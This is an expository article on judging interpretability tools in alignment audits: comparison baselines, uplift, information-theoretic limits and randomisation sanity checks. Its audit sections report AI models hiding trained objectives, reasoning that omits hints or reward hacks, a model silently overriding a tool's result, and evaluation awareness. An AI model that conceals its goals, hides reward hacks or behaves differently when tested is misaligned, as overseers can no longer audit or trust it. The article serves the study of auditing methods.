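# Choosing the baseline when an interpretability method is credited with insight

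## Interpretability tools, alignment audits and the question of credit

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained AI model produces its outputs, usually by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Language models learn their strategies from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by engineers, and those strategies end up spread over billions of computations. Researchers have built many tools for reading these computations, and some AI developers now use them in safety checks before releasing a model.

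An interpretability tool can produce a true and striking statement about a model that is still useless because the user already knew it, could have read it in the model's replies, or would have guessed it. How much credit the tool deserves therefore depends on what the same user would have found without it. Researchers have made this comparison in several ways, and the choice of method can determine whether a tool looks valuable.

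### What an auditor does

An alignment audit is a systematic search for a model's hidden objectives. The term comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extends it to any hidden or unintended behaviour. Ordinary safety testing checks whether a model ever behaves badly. An audit also examines why the model behaves as it does, because a model that behaves well during a test may do so for a bad reason and may not continue afterwards.

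The target model is the model under investigation, and the auditor is the person or AI agent investigating it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a long task in many steps. An auditor with black-box access works only with the target model's inputs and outputs. The auditor can hold conversations with the model, change its standing instructions, or write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. White-box access means reading or changing the model's internals, especially its activations, which are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input.

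### Why auditors distrust a model's own account

Asking the target model what drives its behaviour takes almost no effort, and the answer is sometimes right. But it can also be wrong in ways that cannot be detected from the answer alone. For its 2025 study, Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the automated graders that rate a chatbot's replies during training. Anthropic then trained it never to admit this. The model put chocolate into a sushi recipe because it had learned from its training documents that reward models give high marks to recipes with chocolate. When an auditor asked why, it replied vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour.

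A model's account of its own computation can be wrong even if nobody trained it to conceal anything. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model ran two computations in parallel, one estimating the approximate total and the other determining its last digit. Yet when asked how it reached 95, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. It may have learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, while developing its own method for doing it.

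Many recent models also write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives an auditor more to read. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions, put them to 12 openly available reasoning models and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. The share of those cases in which the written reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. The rate also depends on how the reasoning is graded. In related work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

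Training can make a model's written reasoning less complete. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the written reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) that went unmentioned in that reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

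*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) concludes that written reasoning is more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying sound ones. That seems about right. Still, reasoning is good evidence when it mentions the decisive hint nine times in ten, as it did for the best of Young's models, so a fair test of an interpretability tool compares it with an auditor who has read that reasoning.

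### The main kinds of tool

A saliency map is a picture or list of scores showing which parts of an input most affected the output. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) applies such scores to hospital notes that a model uses to predict when patients will go home. In the note "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", the scores highlight the word "tomorrow", which suggests the model may be relying on the staff's own forecast.

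A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations (its internal numbers) to answer one question fixed in advance. A probe might indicate that a model has a misaligned objective but, as *Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out, it cannot show what that objective is.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what each feature represents from the texts that activate it. When a model writes an omelette recipe, we would expect features about cooking to be active. In the chocolate-adding model, Anthropic also found active features about the biases of reward models.

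Steering changes a model's activations rather than reading them. The researcher adds or subtracts the numbers that represent a concept and observes the effect on the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the rabbit concept, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they added the concept "green", it ended in "green", even though this broke the rhyme.

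An activation verbaliser is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions about those activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) took models that give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, passed their activations to an oracle and asked it for the word. Another kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes an activation without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together, one to turn an activation into text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text. They rewarded descriptions that allowed the activation to be rebuilt accurately.

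Verbalisers are easy to over-credit because they produce fluent sentences. Some of these sentences are false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows a description that quotes a phrase about a white jacket from a text containing no such phrase. Even a correct description may owe nothing to the model's inner workings. Activations carry a lot of information about the surrounding words, so a verbaliser can reconstruct the passage and answer from that alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this confound. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested for it by giving a language model only the input text, without the activations. On some tasks, the activations added nothing to the text, which the auditor already had.

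### What "the tool revealed it" means

Someone who says that a tool revealed a fact about a target model is claiming both that the fact is true and that the auditor would have missed it without the tool. The second claim is counterfactual, because it concerns an audit that nobody carried out. Checking the finding against the model, however carefully, tests only the first claim.

Suppose an auditor examines a furniture retailer's shopping assistant using twenty logged conversations. In fourteen of them the customer asks for a comparison, and in thirteen of those the assistant recommends the retailer's own brand, once for a desk the customer has just described as too wide. The auditor runs a sparse autoencoder over the conversations, finds a strongly active feature labeled "promoting in-house products", and reports that interpretability has revealed a hidden commercial bias. The label is accurate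 and the bias is real, but a colleague with the same conversations and the same amount of time would have reported the same bias without the autoencoder, so the tool added nothing to the discovery. It might have added a great deal if the recommendations had looked even-handed and the feature had still been active.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "elicitation confounder" for a closely related mistake, which is to credit a white-box tool with something that prompting the model would have revealed anyway.

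Anthropic found a case of misplaced credit in its own work. Four teams investigated the chocolate-adding model in an auditing game, a test in which auditors look for a behaviour that someone has trained into a model. One researcher on the best-performing team succeeded in only 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, browsed the features that became active and found the training documents about reward-model biases. At first the researchers thought they had drawn hidden knowledge out of the model. Then they used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by closeness of meaning, and it found the documents equally well.

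The result reversed when the starting point was the chocolate omelette recipe. Searching with the recipe as the query returned only more recipes, whereas the autoencoder features active while the model wrote the recipe led back to the reward-model biases. The autoencoder therefore earned some credit in this use, but no special credit in the earlier one. The researchers could not have learned this from the autoencoder's output alone and had to run the search for comparison.

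### Compared with what

The phrase "without the tool" leaves open what the auditor has instead. Researchers have filled the gap with several comparison conditions:

- In a no-tool baseline, the same auditor does the same task on the same budget without the interpretability tool, and if that auditor sees the target model's inputs and outputs and nothing else, the condition is a transcript-only baseline.
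- A placebo explanation looks like the output of the tool but carries no information about the case at hand.
- A computational null is a version of the network, for instance one with random weights, that researchers know to lack the mechanism they are looking for.
- A simple-method baseline applies a cheaper or older technique, such as the semantic search above, to the same task.
- A prior-only baseline consists of guesses from general knowledge and the task description, with no access to the target model.

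Uplift is the auditor's score with the tool minus the score in one of these conditions, so an uplift figure means little until the reader knows which condition was the baseline.

### Generating, choosing and corroborating

A tool may help at one stage of an audit and be useless at another. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between generating a hypothesis about a behaviour, choosing between hypotheses, and corroborating a hypothesis the auditor already held.

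An episode from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates hypothesis generation. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. NLA descriptions of its activations repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian, often before the prompt contained any plausible cue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. The NLA descriptions came before the hypothesis, but whether the tool deserves credit for it depends on whether someone who knew only the symptom would also have suspected bad data. That is not a far-fetched guess.

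Choosing between hypotheses is a different task, because the candidates are already known. In another case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. It might have been deliberately hiding the discrepancy, or it might have computed the answer while reading the question and relied on that. The NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer, not in the words leading up to it, so the researchers favoured the second explanation. They then checked part of it with attribution graphs, a separate technique for estimating which internal features influenced an output. The graphs confirmed that the model had worked out its answer in advance and had given it more weight than the tool's result.

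The hospital study is also a case of choosing, although its description as an audit by interpretability might suggest a larger role for the method. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* flags a word only if it scores highly and matches a list of discharge-related terms, such as "home" and "tomorrow", that the researchers drew up beforehand. The candidates therefore came from general knowledge, and the scores were used to select among them. In the published example, "tomorrow" is removed and "home" is kept.

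When an auditor already has a hypothesis, an interpretability tool can be credited only with corroborating it. Auditors of current models routinely wonder whether the target model treats the audit as a test, which is known as evaluation awareness, so a tool that finds signs of it gives them no new hypothesis, as Karvonen and colleagues note. The finding may still raise their confidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a recent example, the audit of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how firmly the internal readouts tied evaluation awareness to a choice the model made. The score was at least 6 out of 10, the level at which the readouts connect the two, on 43% of the transcripts.

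How much weight such a figure deserves depends on whether the readouts would have differed for a model that did not think it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a check of this kind on Opus 4.6 by also applying their NLA to ordinary use. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from everyday coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The readouts clearly differ between the two settings, but a person who sorted the same transcripts by how much they resemble tests might have produced a similar split. Only a comparison without the tool would show how much of the signal came from inside the model.

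## What each comparison condition removes from the score

Suppose several auditors investigate the same set of models, each with one hidden behaviour, and score a point for every behaviour they identify. A guesser who has read only the task description scores P, for prior. An auditor who also reads the target models' inputs and outputs scores T, for transcript. Another auditor has the transcripts and a placebo tool with uninformative output, and scores B, for blank. The auditor with the transcripts and the real tool scores W, for white-box. The real tool's lead over guesswork then splits into parts:

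W − P = (T − P) + (B − T) + (W − B)

The equation holds for any scores, because T and B cancel out. It is useful because each bracket has a different cause. T − P measures what the auditor learned by watching the model behave. B − T measures the effect of having a tool at all, even if its output is meaningless. The auditor may reread the transcripts to make sense of the output, or may waste an hour on it. W − B measures what the content of the real output contributed.

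### A worked example

Suppose that, out of 100 hidden behaviours, the guesser identifies 30, the transcript-only auditor 45, the auditor with the placebo tool 50 and the auditor with the real tool 56. Suppose also that another auditor, with a simpler tool such as keyword search, identifies 58.

Measured against guesswork, the real tool earns 26 points. Against the transcript-only baseline it earns 11, against the placebo 6, and against the simpler tool −2. All four figures describe the same tool and the same 56 successes. A developer could truthfully announce that auditors with the tool found 26 more behaviours than guesswork did, although reading the transcripts accounts for 15 of them. (In a real study, a gap of 6 in 100 could easily be chance.)

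Despite the −2, the real tool may help someone who already has the simpler one, because the two tools may succeed on different models. Testing this requires giving some auditors both.

B − T can be the larger part of a tool's apparent benefit. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people used an AI's prediction to help judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps showing which words had influenced the prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. The content of the real heatmaps therefore accounts for about 3 points, and even that is uncertain because the confidence intervals of the two figures overlap.

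### What a placebo comparison assumes

Medical researchers make the same subtractions in trials with three groups of patients, who receive a treatment, a placebo or nothing. *Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?* (Howick, Friedemann and colleagues, 2013) analysed 152 such trials. In the 115 that measured outcomes on a continuous scale, the placebo's advantage over no treatment did not differ significantly from the treatment's advantage over the placebo. In the 37 with yes-or-no outcomes, the treatment's advantage was the larger of the two.

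Subtracting B from W isolates the effect of the tool's content only if the real and placebo tools affect the auditor equally in every other respect. Nikolakopoulou, Chaimani and colleagues (2023), in *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?*, describe how this assumption fails in medicine. Patients who notice side effects may conclude that they are taking the real drug and expect more from it, and the trial then overstates what the drug does. An auditor could also recognize a placebo. If the placebo tool describes a conversation about tax law as a passage on gardening, the auditor will stop consulting it, and W − B will include some of the benefit of having a tool they trust.

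The control group can distort the result too. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues reanalysed 123 studies of psychotherapy for depression. The odds of improvement with cognitive behavioural therapy were 4.59 times those of patients on a waiting list, but only 1.70 times those of patients who took a placebo pill. Patients on a waiting list did worse than patients who received no treatment. Similarly, human auditors who know their colleagues have a better tool may try less hard, which would lower T and make the tool look more effective than it is.

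A placebo comparison can also hide harm. Suppose the invented scores were instead T = 45, B = 38 and W = 43. The tool's content now adds 5 points, so a study with only a placebo arm would report a success. But the auditors would have done better with no tool, because the extra reading lowered their scores by more than the content raised them.

### A limit on what a white-box signal can add

How large could the gain over a transcript be, if the auditor made perfect use of everything available? Zhong and colleagues answer this in Proposition 2.1 of *Pando*. Their auditor has to predict whether a target model will answer yes or no to a new input. Call the new input X and the model's answer Y. The auditor has a transcript D of earlier questions and answers, and an explanation V that the auditor obtained by prompting the model. The white-box tool supplies a further signal, S. Write A(D, V) for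 the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve from the transcript, the explanation and the new input, and A(D, V, S) for the best accuracy with the signal as well. Then

0 ≤ A(D, V, S) − A(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; S | D, V, X) )

The last term, a conditional mutual information, measures how much learning S reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows D, V and X. It is measured in nats, and learning the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats. If the signal provides 0.02 nats, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points, because the square root of half of 0.02 is 0.1. If the signal provides no information about Y beyond what the auditor already has, the tool adds no points.

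The gain in accuracy cannot be negative because a predictor can ignore the signal. For the upper limit, suppose a predictor gives "yes" a probability of q. Guessing the more likely answer is the best strategy, and it is correct with probability ½ + |q − ½|. If the signal changes q to q′, this probability rises by at most |q′ − q|, so the average gain in accuracy cannot exceed the average shift in q. By Pinsker's inequality, each shift is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The average of that divergence is the conditional mutual information. Averaging inside the square root instead of outside it can only raise the limit, so the average gain is at most the square root of half the conditional mutual information.

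Sometimes the limit is almost exact. Suppose the transcript makes both answers equally likely, and the signal shifts the odds to 60–40 in one direction or the other. The signal then provides 0.020 nats of information, and accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the full 10 points allowed. In other cases the limit is far above the actual gain. Suppose the transcript already makes "yes" 90% likely, and the signal moves this to 85% or 95% with equal chance. The signal provides 0.014 nats, so the proposition allows a gain of up to 8.5 points, but accuracy doesn't change because "yes" is still the best guess. The auditor's confidence becomes more accurate, but counting only right answers would not show this improvement.

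### The elicitation confounder

The proposition makes the elicitation confounder precise. If the explanation V already lets the auditor predict every answer, the signal cannot improve those predictions, however accurately it reflects the model's internals. A study that compares the tool with an auditor who never asked for an explanation leaves V out of the baseline, so it may report a large uplift that a few good prompts would also have produced.

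In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), auditors tried to extract facts that models had learned to keep secret. In two settings, prefilling (writing the opening words of the model's reply) succeeded more than 90% of the time. White-box techniques also beat an auditor working from ordinary inputs and outputs, but they were less successful than prefilling. Their uplift is therefore positive or negative depending on how the black-box auditor prompts the model. To avoid this problem, Zhong and colleagues recommend giving the black-box baseline the same transcript and query budget, so that only the tool's output differs.

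A signal can also be informative on its own but add almost nothing to the evidence already available. Karvonen and colleagues had AI agents predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They scored the agents by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. Supporting clues in NLA descriptions of the model's activations predicted the right answer with a score of 0.60. An agent that read only the transcript scored 0.77, and adding the clues to its prediction changed its score by 0.001.

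The same reasoning works for baselines other than prompting. To test whether a tool adds anything to semantic search, researchers can give every auditor the search results but only some of them the tool. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies this idea to probes. It trains one probe on a baseline representation plus the representation under study, and another on the baseline plus a constant, then compares how well they predict.

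A placebo contains no information for anyone, so for an ideal auditor B equals T, and all of W − T is due to content. Researchers need a placebo arm only because real auditors respond to things other than information.

### What activations can tell an auditor that a transcript cannot

A network computes its activations from its weights and the text it has read. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the activations contain nothing new for an ideal auditor who knows the weights, because such an auditor could work them out from the transcript. For an auditor who does not know the weights, the activations can carry information about the weights, including tendencies the model acquired in training. In practice, an auditor who has the weights as a file but cannot tell what they do is in much the same position.

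Denamganaï proves that an NLA description adds nothing for an ideal reader who has the transcript when the fact in question depends only on the conversation, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. In experiments, the descriptions were also a poor substitute for the transcript. A language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of similar false ones. When given shuffled evidence, which was unrelated to the conversation, it scored 0.60 on a scale where chance is 0.50, so the wording of the accounts partly revealed the answer. Denamganaï therefore used this score as the floor. Reading the transcript closed 92% to 100% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, while reading the NLA descriptions closed 12% for one target model and about 25% for another.

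Such a test covers only facts that the transcript settles, so it doesn't show that NLAs are useless to auditors. A fairer test would use a question about the model's own processing, such as whether a hint caused its answer. Denamganaï tried this too. A probe could find the hint's influence in the activations, so the information was there, but readers of the NLA descriptions recovered little of it.

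In a related result, Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from a model's input and prediction gives no benefit to an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such an explanation can help only readers who aren't using all the information in front of them, though it is usually safe to assume that human readers aren't.

### Real auditors

Mutual information does not measure the effort needed to extract it. A tool that marks the three relevant turns in a 400-page transcript adds no mutual information, but an auditor with one hour may find the hidden behaviour only with the tool's help. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer has the computing power to extract. Computation can create this usable information, but not mutual information. A tool that saves work therefore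 deserves credit, but how much depends on the auditor's time, since the same auditor might not need the tool if given a month.

Real auditors can also do worse with a tool than without one, which is impossible for an ideal predictor. When Karvonen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predicting agent, it scored 0.793 from the transcript alone and 0.654 with NLA descriptions as well. One of their examples, from an earlier run, shows how a description can mislead. A target model had to look up the goals of a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user had not named a channel. The model filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent inferred that the model had chosen the name for that reason. It lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56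 to 0.32. In fact, changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

Some auditors fall between these cases, gaining something from a tool but less than they could. Guo and colleagues simulated an audit in which a language model judged whether a target model's training data had included toxic comments. Features beyond the sparse autoencoder's top three added no useful information. The tool raised the auditor's accuracy by 2 points with three features and by 4 with five, both well below what the information allowed.

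*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) traces such shortfalls to two kinds of error. The paper studies monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and proves a limit for them of the same form as Proposition 2.1 but twice as large. A monitor may misjudge what the reasoning will lead the model to do, or it may fail to recognise misconduct even when it has correct information about what the model did. Users of interpretability tools face similar risks, since they can misread a feature's label or read it correctly and miss its importance. Low uplift may therefore mean that the tool provides little useful information or that its user needs training, and the score alone does not distinguish between the two.

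### Ceilings and floors

Task difficulty also limits uplift. If transcript-only auditors already identify 95 behaviours out of 100, even a perfect tool can add only 5. If the task is so hard that nobody can turn a clue into a correct answer, a tool that supplies good clues may add nothing to the score. Zhong and colleagues saw both effects. The best tool's lead was largest on rules of intermediate difficulty. Comparing uplift between two studies is therefore risky unless their baselines scored similarly.

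One remedy, which Denamganaï uses, is to report how much of the gap between the baseline and the maximum score a tool closes. In the invented example, the real tool gains 6 of the 50 points between the placebo score and a perfect score, or 12%. A tool that raises a score from 95 to 98 gains only 3 points but closes 60% of the gap. This calculation requires a known maximum, which may be lower than 100. Karvonen and colleagues note that some of their questions may be impossible to answer without running the experiment, so they report plain uplift over the transcript-only baseline.

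Guo and colleagues propose estimating the room for improvement before testing any explanation. They compare an ideal decision-maker who has all the inputs with one who has only the prior probabilities. If the difference is small, the task is a poor test of any tool. Auditors can approximate this with little effort by running the transcript-only arm first and discarding the tasks that it nearly always solves.

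### Matching the claim to the comparison

All the scores so far come from the same target models and differ only in what the auditor has. A computational null changes the network instead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a hypothesis test. Researchers apply the method to many randomised versions of the network and check whether its explanation of the real network fits better than chance would predict. Passing the test is evidence that the explanation depends on what the network learned. No auditor takes part, so the test can't show that the explanation helps anyone.

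The prior-only baseline is far too lenient for judging the tool's total score, because it counts everything the auditor learned from the transcripts as the tool's contribution. It is better suited to judging a particular finding. If people who have never seen the target model would guess the finding from the task description, it is hard to call it a discovery, even if the tool reported it first. A finding that nobody would have guessed may still have been obvious from the transcripts, so a claim that the tool discovered it must also pass the transcript-only comparison.

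| Claim about the tool | Comparison it needs | Rival explanation under test | Credit in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reflects this trained model | Computational null | The method produces equally convincing results for a randomised network | Not measured |
| It adds to the transcript | Transcript-only baseline, with equally good prompting | The auditor could have found the answer in the model's replies | 11 |
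| Its content did the work | Placebo explanation | Any plausible-looking tool would have helped as much | 6 |
| It is worth its cost | Simpler method on the same budget | A cheaper technique finds as much | −2 |
| It was a discovery | Prior-only baseline | An informed person would have guessed it | 26 |

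## Randomisation tests: does the explanation depend on the trained model?

If a tool explains what a network has learned, its output should change when researchers erase that learning. They can check this quickly, before measuring uplift, by comparing the trained network with a computational null, such as a copy with random weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and most later work on the subject responds to or extends that paper.

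"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. The edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the saliency map shows the bird's outline, a viewer is likely to conclude that the network looked at the bird. But the edge detector would draw the same outline for any network, even a broken one.

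### Randomising the weights

Most of the methods in the 2018 study start from the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's score for a class. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values along the way, which gives cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarser map, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the output of guided backpropagation. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients does the same, but first averages the gradient over a series of scaled copies of the image.

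The parameter test works as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards, block by block, until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, a standard image classifier, this took 17 steps.
4. Measure how closely each new map resembles the original.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact, to see which layers a map depended on.

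They measured the resemblance between two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the pixels' scores, one with plus and minus signs kept and one with them removed. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with random noise, and all four results were within 0.005 of zero.

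Gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. For example, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a random network and one trained to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, so a doctor could not have used the map to find out what the trained network had learned about bones.

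For integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the result depended on whether the rank correlation included signs. With signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but without them it stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird after many blocks of randomisation. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients, which produced maps with much the same visible structure.

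### Shuffling the labels

The label test compares the saliency maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a fresh network trained on the same images with their labels shuffled. The second network can succeed in training only by memorising each image's label. In the 2018 experiments, it reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

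Suppose we randomly reassigned the diagnoses in a collection of CT scans and retrained the network. If the maps stayed the same, they could not have been explaining the relation between a scan and its diagnosis. In the experiments, randomising the labels substantially changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits. An analyst who saw only the integrated-gradients map from this network could easily have mistaken it for a legitimate explanation.

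### Why the verdicts moved

Later researchers accepted the idea of the test but showed that its results depend on how one runs it.

The result of a randomisation test depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains a digit and nothing else. If a random network responds to anything other than blank background, its saliency map will highlight the digit, and so will the map of a trained network that reads the digit properly. The two maps then agree even though the saliency method is working correctly. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the comparison.

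Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the correct map must differ from a random network's map. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from a fixed group of classes that included the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso on the trained network but both pictures on an untrained one, so it passed, as did ordinary gradients. This refutes the strong claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. The result is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use the method on ordinary photographs, where its maps still look much the same for trained and untrained networks.

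The similarity measure makes a difference as well. SSIM multiplies several terms, one of which is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the term is close to zero. A "method" that printed fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a general version of this result. They argue that it favours gradients, which in deep networks look a lot like noise. When they instead blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and watched how far the network's prediction fell, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods.

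The order of randomisation also matters, because starting at the output leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strongly active regions also tend to stay important under random weights. Binder and colleagues proved that if every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of equal size, random weights will give the weaker group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. After the researchers randomised a late layer of one such network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals, so a map that had changed completely would have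 been wrong about that network.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for "model parameter randomisation test") averages the maps of about 50 slightly altered copies of an image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank, but only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Efficient MPRT avoids similarity measures altogether. It randomises the whole network and calculates

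(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

where H is the entropy of a map's scores, a measure of how disordered they are. The map should become more disordered once the network has nothing left to explain. Under this test guided backpropagation moved above the gradient methods, reversing the 2018 order. As a check on the test itself, the researchers entered a purely random map as a competitor. It generally scored worse than under the original test, as it should, but it did not always come last.

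Every real method they examined changed at least somewhat when the network was randomised, so all of them passed the test as a yes-or-no check. Binder and colleagues had already recommended using it only that way. The reversals support their recommendation, because a ranking that flips with the choice of similarity measure is weak evidence of which method to trust.

### What a pass is worth

A program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw whatever picture comes out. Changing a single weight would produce an unrelated picture, so the program would pass the parameter test while explaining nothing. The test measures only whether the output depends on the weights, which is why the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet.

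Given the results on MNIST and skip connections, the claim that passing the test is necessary needs a qualification. A method has to give different explanations for two networks only when the correct explanations differ. On a task where the correct explanations clearly differ, failing the test is strong grounds for rejecting a method, but passing only means that the test hasn't ruled it out.

Researchers can also adjust a method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies existing saliency maps by comparing each pixel's gradients across all possible labels, instead of using only the gradient for the predicted label. With this change, gradient-times-input passed the 2018 tests. The paper suggests only that the change "possibly" improves the maps, and passing the tests wouldn't support a much stronger claim.

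*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that conclusions from image classifiers do not transfer directly to text classifiers. Anyone who uses a saliency method on a language model therefore needs to run the randomisation test again.

### Probes and control tasks

Probes raise a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that by 2019 researchers had found that probes could recover linguistic information from randomised networks with surprisingly high accuracy. This works because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so the activations still indicate which word came in. Words by themselves reveal a lot about grammar. For example, "the" is almost always an article. A probe with enough capacity can therefore learn a lookup table from words to parts of speech without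 using anything the network learned.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network cannot have learned the labels, so any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, while a simpler probe scores 95% and 65%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 30 points instead of 7, so it gives much better evidence of what the network has learned.

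A control task randomises the labels and leaves the network unchanged. It guards against a probe that is too powerful, but it can't show whether the network's layers computed the information or passed it on from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network. Testing that requires a network with randomised layers. Neither comparison shows whether the model uses the information when it produces an answer.

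### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE is harder to test in this way because nobody specifies in advance what its features should represent. Researchers usually judge the features by an automated interpretability score. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and describes the feature. It then reads passages with certain words marked and uses the description to decide whether the feature was active on those words. A high score means the description predicts where the feature is active.

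Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Besides the trained models, they used the models before any training, copies with all the weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and copies that kept only their trained word embeddings. As a negative control, they replaced the trained model's word embeddings with fresh noise at every word, so a repeated word got a different embedding each time.

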